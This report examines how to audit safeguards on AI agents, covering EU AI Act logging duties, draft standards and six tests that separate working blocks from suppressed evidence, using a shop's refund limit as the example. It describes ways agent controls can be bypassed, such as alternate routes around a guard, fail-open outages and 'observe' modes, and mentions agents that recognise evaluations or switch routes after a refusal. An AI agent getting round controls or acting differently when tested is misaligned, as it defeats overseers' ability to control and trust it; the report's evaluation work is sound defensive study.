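Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the regulation left unchanged. But the regulation postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

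Systems already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. A recruitment agent released to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from all six duties for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

### A complete log of unlawful rejections

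Suppose a recruitment agent released in 2028 reads job applications and emails rejections. In one month it rejects 400 qualified people because of their age, and its log accurately records each rejection. The provider has satisfied Article 12 even though 400 people lost their chance of an interview.

Other duties in the Act could help prevent or correct age discrimination by a hiring system. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, reduce them and test the system against thresholds set in advance. Article 14 requires that the employer's staff be able to override a rejection. Under Article 26, an employer that has reason to think the system presents such a risk must suspend its use. Under Article 20, the provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the Act. Unlawful age discrimination would also be a serious incident under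 Article 73. Discrimination law applies whatever the log contains.

Deleting the 400 entries after a week would breach the duty to keep logs. If the software never wrote them, a case would more naturally rest on Article 12, because the missing events would have helped to identify a risk. Either way, an inspector would first have to discover the gap. Zhao proved that a log cannot support a claim of full compliance without a second record, which Article 12 does not require. In this case, the rejected applicants have such a record in their inboxes.

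The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain AI systems, including many that run on a general-purpose model from the same company. It can fine a company solely for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. If a company doesn't comply with an order to provide information, the office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until it does.

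### Draft standards for logging, identity and documentation

A company that follows a *harmonised* standard, one that the EU has accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Two draft standards on logging are relevant to Article 12, but neither was final as of its last known status.

ISO/IEC 24970 is the international standard for AI system logging. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of requirements and an information model for logging events, designed for use with a risk management system. The standard therefore relies on other measures to reduce risk. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage, and Zhao still listed it at that stage in September.

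CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, sets out requirements and guidance for logging. According to its catalogue entry, it went out for formal comment on 28 May 2026 and has a publication date of 30 May 2027, six months before Article 12 first applies. Zhao found it "Under Approval" on 29 September 2026. Until such standards are ready, companies can use guides such as the one on records from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, though it is not legally binding.

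The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working-group draft called AIMS on identity for AI agents. According to Zhao, it was still at its first version in September 2026 and creates no legal duty. AIMS requires audit records to be tamper-evident and to include seven fields. These fields include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, so an entry could read "send email" without naming the recipient.

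Under AIMS, a click in the agent's own chat window counts as authorisation only if it is tied to a permission from a separate server. But each deployment decides which actions need such a permission, so a company could adopt AIMS with a very permissive policy.

Two drafts from the US standards agency NIST concern what people write about AI before or after it runs. NIST AI 300-1, published in July 2026 as an initial public draft, provides templates for documenting datasets and models. It leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined field for an approval gate. Zhao's comment to NIST proposed asking what decides whether an action the model requests takes effect, which would identify the enforcement point.

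NIST AI 200-2, also an initial public draft in September, covers evaluation and cautions that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". A company could therefore report a high score without testing whether its own system blocks anything.

### The White House accord

The nearest deadlines in the United States come from a voluntary agreement. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported this in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, traces these commitments to an accord signed on 29 September.

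Zhao notes that under the international assurance standard ISAE 3000, a practitioner asks before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria to judge against. Here the deadline for auditors falls a month before the deadline for minimum standards, so an early audit may have to use criteria that the company and its auditor choose themselves. The companies also hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform there.

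The next table takes one requirement from each group and shows how little it can achieve alone.

| Requirement | How a company could meet it without preventing anything | What else could catch the company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: automatic logging | Log 400 age-based rejections accurately | Articles 9, 14, 20, 26 and 73; discrimination law |
| Draft logging standards: record events | Record each violation in the right format | The risk management duty in Article 9, if the system is high-risk |
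| IETF draft: tamper-evident audit records | Seal an accurate log of unauthorised emails | The draft's rule on authorisation, if the company's policy requires a permission for each email |
| NIST AI 300-1: document the model | Publish an accurate description and leave the agent unrestricted | Laws on the harm itself, since the draft does not cover whole systems |
| White House accord: hire an outside auditor | Hire one, receive a critical report and change nothing | The internal-control standards due in January, if they require working blocks |

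### Good reasons to remove data from a log

A log can be complete without keeping every detail forever. An agent's log can hold customers' names, medical facts and private messages, and data-protection law limits how much of this a company may keep and for how long. The six-month minimum in Article 19 does not apply where that law provides otherwise. The AI Act itself requires a company that uses sensitive personal data to correct bias to delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, but the company must record why it needed the data.

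Logs can also capture passwords and access keys, which anyone who reads the log could use. A large store of such details attracts attackers, and a second, independent record gives them another place to look. Storage costs money too. If each entry includes a 2-megabyte document, a million entries take up 2 terabytes, while the same entries without the documents might fit on a memory stick.

The way to reconcile these needs with an audit is to remove the sensitive detail and leave the event. This is how the shop could redact the entry for its $340 refund:

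| Field | Original entry | Redacted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,817 | 4,817 |
| Time | 3 March, 14:02 | 3 March, 14:02 |
| Type | Refund | Refund |
| Amount | $340 | $340 |
| Customer | Name and email address | Removed |
| Message | Complaint containing a card number | Removed |
| Reason for redaction | None | Personal data and payment details |

An auditor can still identify the refund as over the limit and match it to the bank's ledger. The shop should always keep the fields that determine compliance, such as the amount here, even if only in a coarser form. For a rule about external email, "recipient outside the company" may be enough. If an auditor needs to know whether two emails went to the same person, the company can replace each address with a code computed from it using a secret key. An ordinary hash gives weaker protection, because someone can hash a list of likely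 addresses and look for a match.

The shop's monthly report should also count redacted entries by reason. If the shop redacts 600 of 10,000 entries, the report should list 9,400 full entries and 600 redacted ones. The total should match the bank's 10,000 refunds. If a filter had deleted 200 entries, the total would be 9,800.

Redaction can break a hash chain, because changing an old entry changes its hash. To avoid this, the shop can store the customer's details outside the chain and put inside it only a hash computed from the details together with a long random number. When the shop deletes the details, it also deletes the random number. The chain still verifies, and nobody can feasibly recover the details by guessing.

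When full entries expire, the shop can keep daily totals by type, including the number over the limit. It should set a retention period that allows for problems found late. Anthropic found the false police tip in its logs after 72 days, so a 30-day retention period would have erased its copy before then.

### Whether rules should prescribe controls or outcomes

A regulator could require particular safeguards, or it could set an outcome rule, which states what must not happen and leaves the method to the company. An outcome rule is attractive because a company can't satisfy it through its records alone. Deleting log entries, for example, would not help the shop comply with a ban on unapproved refunds above $100. An outcome rule also lets the company replace its safeguards as technology changes. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety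 Research Priorities* that governance mechanisms for agents were only beginning to emerge and that the evidence behind current practices varied considerably. A law that prescribed today's safeguards in detail could therefore soon require the wrong ones.

An outcome rule works only if somebody can measure the outcome. Volkswagen's cars, for example, met their emissions limit only during tests. Outcome rules are also weak against rare disasters. If operating without a safeguard creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, a company without it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), whereas an inspector can test for the safeguard in the first year. If the catastrophe does happen, the company may be unable to pay for the damage.

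Such requirements should also be stricter when the possible harm is more severe. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* gives the example of AI in critical infrastructure, where severe risks trigger stricter controls. But a regulator may end up checking documents about prescribed controls instead of the controls themselves, and the allegations against Delve concern such documents.

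Whether a rule should penalize bad outcomes or require a safeguard in advance depends on the harm. Over-limit refunds are frequent, small and visible in the bank's ledger, so an outcome rule suits them. An agent that could delete the only copy of a hospital's records needs a working block before it starts, because a fine afterwards won't restore the records.

A new EU ban combines the two approaches. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not market an AI system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Under the regulation's preamble, providers may choose among measures such as filters, refusals and usage restrictions, but the measures must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of generation. Limiting Grok's public replies would not be enough on its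 own if users could still generate such images privately. For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate body parts or sexual activity, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures people made with Grok.

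## Tests that separate prevention from suppression

Some companies have to show that their safeguards work, for example under the new EU ban on AI-generated intimate images. They need evidence that a log filter could not produce. An *evaluator*, anyone inside or outside the company who judges a mechanism, can get this evidence from six tests. The table shows the expected results for the shop's $100 refund limit.

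| Test | If the mechanism prevents over-limit refunds | If it only suppresses the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map every route to a payment | Every route passes a check that can refuse | Some route has no such check |
| 2. Attempt forbidden refunds on purpose | No money arrives | The money arrives |
| 3. Switch the mechanism off in a safe copy | The copy pays more forbidden refunds | Payments stay the same and only the log changes |
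| 4. Stop the policy service or the logger | Refunds stop too, if the system fails closed | Refunds continue |
| 5. Compare the log with the bank's ledger | The two match, with nothing over the limit | Some payments have no entry or a different amount |
| 6. Look for refusals | The log lists refused attempts | The attempts may be missing altogether |

An evaluator with time for only one test should choose the second, because it is the most direct. The others help to decide where to apply it and how much to trust the result.

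### Mapping the routes to an effect

An agent that operates a computer can often cause the same effect in several ways. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to grant people read access to one code repository. The dialog box on the screen has a guard, but a typed command reaches the same storage and bypasses the guard. An evaluator who tested only the dialog box would see the guard block every forbidden attempt.

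To find such gaps, the evaluator starts from the effect and works backwards through every component that can request it. Suppose this turns up three routes by which the shop's agent can give a customer money:

1. The agent calls the payment service, which pays the customer's card.
2. The agent calls the gift-card system, which adds money to a gift card.
3. The agent fills in a refund form on the shop's back-office web page, which calls the payment service.

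The map is a graph, with a node for each component and an arrow wherever a request can pass from one to the next. A set of enforcement points is a *cut* if every path from the agent to the effect goes through at least one of them. To check this, the evaluator deletes the enforcement points from the graph and looks for a remaining path. If the payment service is the only component that checks the limit, deleting it breaks the card route and the web-page route but leaves the gift-card route intact. The evaluator can therefore predict, before testing any requests, that the limit will fail for gift cards.

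Zhu and Wang's condition is that every path π from a listed starting point to its effect includes at least one component in Cut (V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅, where V(π) is the set of components on the path). Their *graph-cut witness* is a record that the condition held for one version of a system, with digital fingerprints of the route list, the graph and the enforcement points. If the company adds a tool or changes a command, the fingerprints no longer match and somebody has to repeat the check.

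Zhu and Wang built a reference system with 12 kinds of effect and five ways to cause each, which makes 60 routes. They then made 24 faulty versions of the system's map, five of which had a real path around the check, and their program rejected all 24. The program can therefore catch the kinds of fault they thought of, but it cannot check whether the list of routes is complete. They assume it is, so their proof does not cover any route missing from the list.

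In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) offer a way to look for such routes. They identified 15 kinds of path from an agent's decision to an effect, including programs that keep running after a tool call ends and tasks that the agent hands to the scheduler. They then ran a fixed set of 15 actions, covering four of those kinds of path, while a sensor in the operating system's kernel recorded what happened. In one set-up, which combined a permission check in the harness with a gateway in front of the tool servers, eight of the 15 actions still took effect without any policy check, including file writes and direct network connections. The gateway inspected only tool calls that the harness already checked, so adding it closed no gaps.

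Toyoda and colleagues count an action as "checked" once it reaches an enforcement point, even if the enforcement point wrongly allows it, so a complete map doesn't show that the checks are correct.

Zhu and Wang warn that "a signed decision record alone does not establish a realized sink transition". In the shop's case, a signed refusal does not show that the bank kept the money. Zhu and Wang's design reports an action as done only when the system that carried it out returns a matching receipt. If the action may have gone ahead but no valid receipt arrives, the design reports the result as "indeterminate", not "denied".

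In *CATP*, Zhou (2026) found a related weakness in a tool that issues signed receipts for agents' actions. Zhou used a valid key to sign five receipts that contradicted their own supporting evidence, and the tool accepted them until Zhou added the missing comparisons.

### Attempting forbidden actions on purpose

A *seeded violation* is a harmless forbidden action that the evaluator attempts on purpose to see whether a mechanism stops it. For the refund limit, the steps are:

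1. Open customer accounts that the evaluator controls, so that the shop can recover any money it pays out.
2. For each route, prepare forbidden refunds, such as $340, and a few permitted ones, such as $40.
3. Store the list of attempts where neither the agent nor the shop can change it.
4. Send the requests through the real harness and count the money in the test accounts, without relying on the shop's log.

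The test attempts both permitted and forbidden refunds and checks which ones arrive. Only the permitted refunds arrive if the mechanism prevents violations, but both kinds arrive if it suppresses evidence, whatever the log contains. The test includes permitted refunds because a payment route that is out of service would also stop the forbidden ones, and an evaluator could mistake the breakdown for a block.

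Evaluators should put tool calls into the harness directly instead of asking the model to make them, because a cautious model might decline to pay $340, and they would then have tested the model instead of the payment service. Toyoda and colleagues replay fixed actions with no model running. Before each run, they send one action that the policy must refuse, and proceed only if the control refuses it and logs the refusal. After the run, they accept a logged refusal only if the operating-system sensor found no trace of the action.

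The list of attempts has to be separate from the log because the log may be wrong about exactly these requests. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in agent systems, stores its list of injected faults apart from the trace that people or programs examine. In one of these faults, a guardrail logs "pass" for a request that breaks the policy, and the benchmark lists it as expected to be hard to diagnose.

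Counting effects at the target can clearly distinguish a working block from a missing one. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected invalid or outdated permissions into agents' requests to a stand-in target, which had its own database of effects. When the agent software proceeded anyway, all 100 unauthorised actions took effect. When it refused invalid permissions, none did. Because the count came from the target, missing entries in the software's own log could not have improved its score.

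A seeded test covers only the requests that the evaluator thinks to try. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own governance system, which can intercept an agent's calls at four points. When the same request could pass through more than one of these points, the decisions agreed, with one exception. At the interception point for coding agents, a request containing a whole number of 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) or more never reached the policy service. If the session's settings let calls proceed without a decision, nothing stopped it. Only 5 of 1,360 generated test cases exposed the fault, so a random sample of 20 would have had about a 7% chance of including one.

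### Sixty attempts on three routes

Suppose the evaluator seeds 20 over-limit refunds on each of the shop's three routes. The permitted refunds all arrive, so every route is working.

| Route | Forbidden attempts | Paid | Block rate | True leak rates that fit the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0–14% |
| Gift cards | 20 | 20 | 0% | 86–100% |
| Back-office page | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0–14% |
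| All routes pooled | 60 | 20 | 67% | Not meaningful |

The pooled block rate of 67% doesn't match the rate on any single route, and it depends on how the evaluator divided the attempts among the routes. With 100 attempts on the payment service, 100 on the back-office page and 20 on gift cards, the same controls would block 200 of 220, or 91%.

The agent has no reason to spread its requests evenly across routes. If it finds that the payment service refuses large refunds, it can switch to gift cards, and all 200 of the month's over-limit refunds can go through. The evaluator should therefore report each route separately and judge the limit by the worst one.

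The last column of the table shows how little 20 attempts can establish. Let p be the *leak rate*, the chance that a forbidden refund goes through. If the attempts are independent, the probability that none of the 20 goes through is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a mechanism lets through 14% of forbidden refunds, a test of 20 attempts will still find no leaks about one time in 20. At 200 attempts a month, that mechanism would let through about 28 refunds. A result of 0 leaks in 20 attempts therefore shows only, with 95% confidence, that the leak rate is below about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 attempts without a leak, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. Three divided by the number of attempts is a quick approximation of the limit.

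Even these figures assume that the attempts are independent. Software usually treats identical requests identically, so 20 copies of one $340 refund may provide little more evidence than one. A similar problem arises in *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026), where Oathpost returned 125,112 decisions while Shaw caused crashes and other faults, and none was missing from its records. The quick approximation would put the rate of missing records below 0.0024%. Shaw doesn't treat that figure as a real bound, because records were at risk mainly in the fraction of a second around each fault, and Shaw repeated most faults only five times.

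An evaluator of the refund limit should therefore vary the amount, currency, customer and time of day, retry after a refusal, and include unusual inputs such as very large numbers.

### Switching the mechanism off in a copy

An evaluator can check a mechanism against the earlier table of causal signatures by running a copy of the shop's system with a stand-in for the bank. The evaluator sends the same requests with the mechanism on and off, then compares the payments.

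Testing a tool in a copy of the system lets the evaluator hold everything else constant. Comparing the months before and after a company installs the tool gives weaker evidence, because other things change over the same months. *FIRE* (2026) compares the burden from failures in large-scale software experiments before and after guardrails were introduced, and describes the result as "an observed containment outcome, not a causal estimate" of any fall in the underlying fault rate.

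Switching layers on one at a time can also show which ones matter. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five increasingly strict sets of rules on agents that use tools. Checks on the form of each request and broad limits on which tools an agent could use made no measurable difference to misuse, but the next set of rules did (p < 0.001). The early layers were checks on the causal path, so they would have looked effective on a map of the routes, but they were not enough by themselves.

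Because one block can back up another, the evaluator should also switch off overlapping mechanisms together. The copy may differ from the live system in an important setting. Oathpost, for example, has an "observe" mode that logs the policy decision but always lets the action proceed. Companies use it to try out a policy without disrupting work. If the copy enforces the limit and the live system only observes, the copy will pass the test and the shop will still lose money. A few seeded refunds on the live system would reveal the difference.

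### Stopping the policy service or the logger

A system *fails closed* if actions stop when a check is unavailable, and it *fails open* if they go ahead. In Tallam's architecture, failing closed means that an action proceeds only if every applicable layer approves it. To find out which the shop's system does, the evaluator stops the policy service in the copy, sends permitted and forbidden refunds, and counts the payments. The evaluator then restarts the service and repeats the test with the logger stopped.

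If refunds stop when the policy service does, the service is on the causal path. If they continue, the mechanism may act only on records, or it may be a real block that fails open. Testing seeded refunds while the service is running will distinguish the two. A real block that fails open still leaves the shop unprotected during every outage, and an attacker may be able to cause one.

Oathpost's policy service writes each decision to a database before it answers. In a study of Oathpost's records, Shaw killed that database for 20 seconds in each of five runs. A program in a fail-closed role attempted 2,183 calls. The system refused 199 and ran the other 1,984, each with a recorded permission. A program in an observing role, which fails open, made 1,888 calls, all of which ran. For 62 of those there was no decision, only a marker that recorded the gap. Shaw also killed the policy service and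 a memory store that it uses, and again no fail-closed call ran without a recorded permission.

Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles that enforce the policy. If a customer never changed that setting, a block that works on ordinary days could stop working during an outage.

Overload needs a separate test, because a system that handles a complete stoppage well may handle a partial one badly. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) tested systems that supply an agent's rules as text in the model's input, in cases where the rules did not all fit. One set-up supplied as many rules as it could, and it ran the model with active rules missing in all 48 cases. With a check before the model started, the system stopped in all 48.

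Failing closed isn't always the safer choice. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) makes it the default for robots but warns that it may cause failures in time-critical operations. A customer can wait an hour for a refund, but a robot that halts while lifting something heavy may drop it. In such cases the evaluator should test for a safe fallback, not just for a stop.

### Comparing the log with an independent record

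In the fifth test, the evaluator compares the shop's log with the bank's ledger in both directions. It makes sense to cover the period of the seeded attempts, so that there is something to find. The evaluator should list the legitimate exceptions in advance, as Dai and colleagues did for their fairest test of a second ledger.

A crash can also leave a payment without an entry. Xu interrupted agent software after an action had taken effect but before the software had recorded its completion. All 170 such effects lacked a completed entry when the software had no durable ledger of its actions, and none did when it had the ledger and a recovery procedure. Gaps from crashes cluster around outages and include permitted refunds, while a filter mainly removes entries for refunds that break the rule.

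A log entry without a matching payment may also have an innocent explanation. In Shaw's runs, Oathpost recorded decisions for 287 requests whose senders never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two seconds that its client software normally waits. A fail-closed client would have refused those calls even if the log recorded them as allowed. An "allowed" entry therefore doesn't show that the action ran, and an auditor who counts such entries as payments will overcount payments.

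The evaluator should compare the details of each action as well as the decisions. In his tests of the four interception points, Shaw injected a fault that dropped part of a request before the policy service received it. In 97 of 217 cases the decision did not change, so only a comparison of the recorded request exposed the fault. Zhou found that one of CATP's adapters joined the parts of a command with spaces. Two different commands could therefore produce the same record, so matching records would not establish which command ran.

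The evaluator needs the map of routes before making this comparison, because the bank's ledger doesn't cover gift cards.

### Looking for refusals

A working block should leave a trail of refused attempts. The evaluator counts the refusals in the log and compares them with the separate list of seeded violations. Suppose this is the result for the three routes:

| Route | Forbidden attempts | Paid | Refusals in the log | Likely explanation |
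|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | 20 | 0 | 20 | A working block that logs what it does |
| Gift cards | 20 | 20 | 0 | No block |
| Back-office page | 20 | 0 | 0 | Something stopped the refunds without logging them |

The gift-card result becomes evidence of suppression if the log also has no entries for the 20 payments. The back-office result shows that missing refusals don't prove suppression. For instance, the form might reject any amount above $100 in the browser, before there is any request to log. Oathpost's fault with very large numbers had a similar result when the session failed closed, because the system refused the call but left no record of a decision.

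Logged refusals don't prove prevention either. In observe mode, Oathpost records a forbidden call as "DENY" in one field and "ALLOW" in another, and the call runs. A dashboard built from the first field alone would count that call as a prevented violation. A dishonest operator could also invent refusals. Refusals are therefore useful evidence only alongside counts of attempts and payments that come from outside the mechanism's own log.

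### Systems that recognise a test

An AI agent might recognise an evaluation, as Volkswagen's software did, and behave better during it. Replaying fixed tool calls avoids this problem for the agent because no model is running. Replay measures how the mechanism responds to a forbidden request, which is the purpose of this test, but it can't measure how often the agent would make such requests on its own.

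The mechanism, or the company that runs it, might still treat test traffic differently. For example, a payment service could enforce the limit only for accounts it knows belong to the evaluator. The best response is to seed violations on the live system at unannounced times, from accounts that resemble ordinary customers, and to compare the log with the bank's ledger for all customers. Spotting test accounts would not help anyone prepare for the ledger comparison, because it covers every real payment.

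### Effects that are too dangerous to seed

An evaluator should not let an agent try to delete the only copy of a hospital's records to test whether it can. The evaluator can use a substitute that the same rule protects, such as a worthless file in the same folder, or replace the final component with a stand-in, as Xu did. The evaluator should use the map to confirm that a request for the substitute passes through the same enforcement points as a request for the real thing. Zhou took roughly this approach with two real coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, inspecting the files on the computer afterwards to check whether the agents had obeyed a refusal. All eight scripted cases came out as expected.

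Testing with a worthless stand-in file leaves untested whether the real records are protected. If the rules name particular files, a spelling mistake could leave the records unprotected even though the stand-in is protected, so someone also has to compare the two rules. The evaluator should confirm from outside the copy that it is isolated. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were supposed to be offline but were not isolated.

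### Effects with no second record

The lack of a second record matters less for a seeded violation, because the evaluator already knows what the agent software attempted and can inspect the target directly. In ordinary use, somebody has to arrange the second record in advance, either by logging the actual effects or by using a gateway's log, as Zhao suggests.

Another option is to separate the record from the agent inside one machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system with three privilege levels enforced by the processor. Agents run at the lowest level. The software that applies the policy and writes a tamper-evident log runs above them, so a compromised agent should be unable to alter the policy or the log. An evaluator who distrusts the company would still want to verify which software and policy it installed.

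These tests don't help with a period that has already passed. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents generate, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage, even without logs. They say it cannot check compliance with a policy or repair altered records. Without an independent record of last month's gift cards, no test can establish how many went out, although a seeded attempt can show whether the route is open today. Two incomplete records might support a capture-recapture estimate, with the kind of uncertainty seen in the workplace-injury studies.

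### The cost of checking actions before they run

Checking every action can add only milliseconds of delay, which bears on the remaining objection that such checks are too slow or too expensive. Nian and colleagues built Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls. It scans the contents of each call, applies the policy and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, with no more than 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay is less than 1% of even a one-second response.

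Other measurements are higher or lower depending on what they include. They come from different machines and can't rank the products.

| Source | What the measurement covers | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam | The policy decision alone | Under 10 microseconds |
| Nian and colleagues | Intercepting and scanning a call and applying the policy | 8.3 milliseconds |
| Shaw | A decision at each of four interception points | 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds |
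| Zhou | A decision and a durable log entry | About 85 milliseconds |

Aegis also supports 14 agent frameworks, so a company probably would not have to rebuild its agents to use such a tool. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set before they had any effect, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. By the formula used above, 48 successes out of 48 are still consistent with a leak rate as high as about 6%, and the true limit could be higher because the researchers chose the attacks rather than drawing them at random. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the shop would hold up about 118 of its 9,800 permitted refunds each month, and the extra staff time and annoyed customers may matter more than the added milliseconds. The tool's builders also produced this evidence themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system.

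Keeping reliable records slows software more than refusing actions does. In Xu's tests, software that only refused invalid permissions was no slower than software that let everything through. The full version, with a durable ledger, recovery after crashes and sealed evidence, completed actions at about one-seventh of the rate. It also would not mark an action as finished without its evidence, so when Xu made the writing of evidence fail, 75 of 100 trials had no clear outcome. Shaw found that writing the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system was lightly loaded, and that one customer organisation could sustain about 58 decisions a second on a laptop.

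Whether that is too slow depends on the agent. A trading system might need thousands of decisions a second, and its owner would have to split the work or accept weaker records for low-risk actions. The shop makes 10,000 refunds a month, about one every four minutes.
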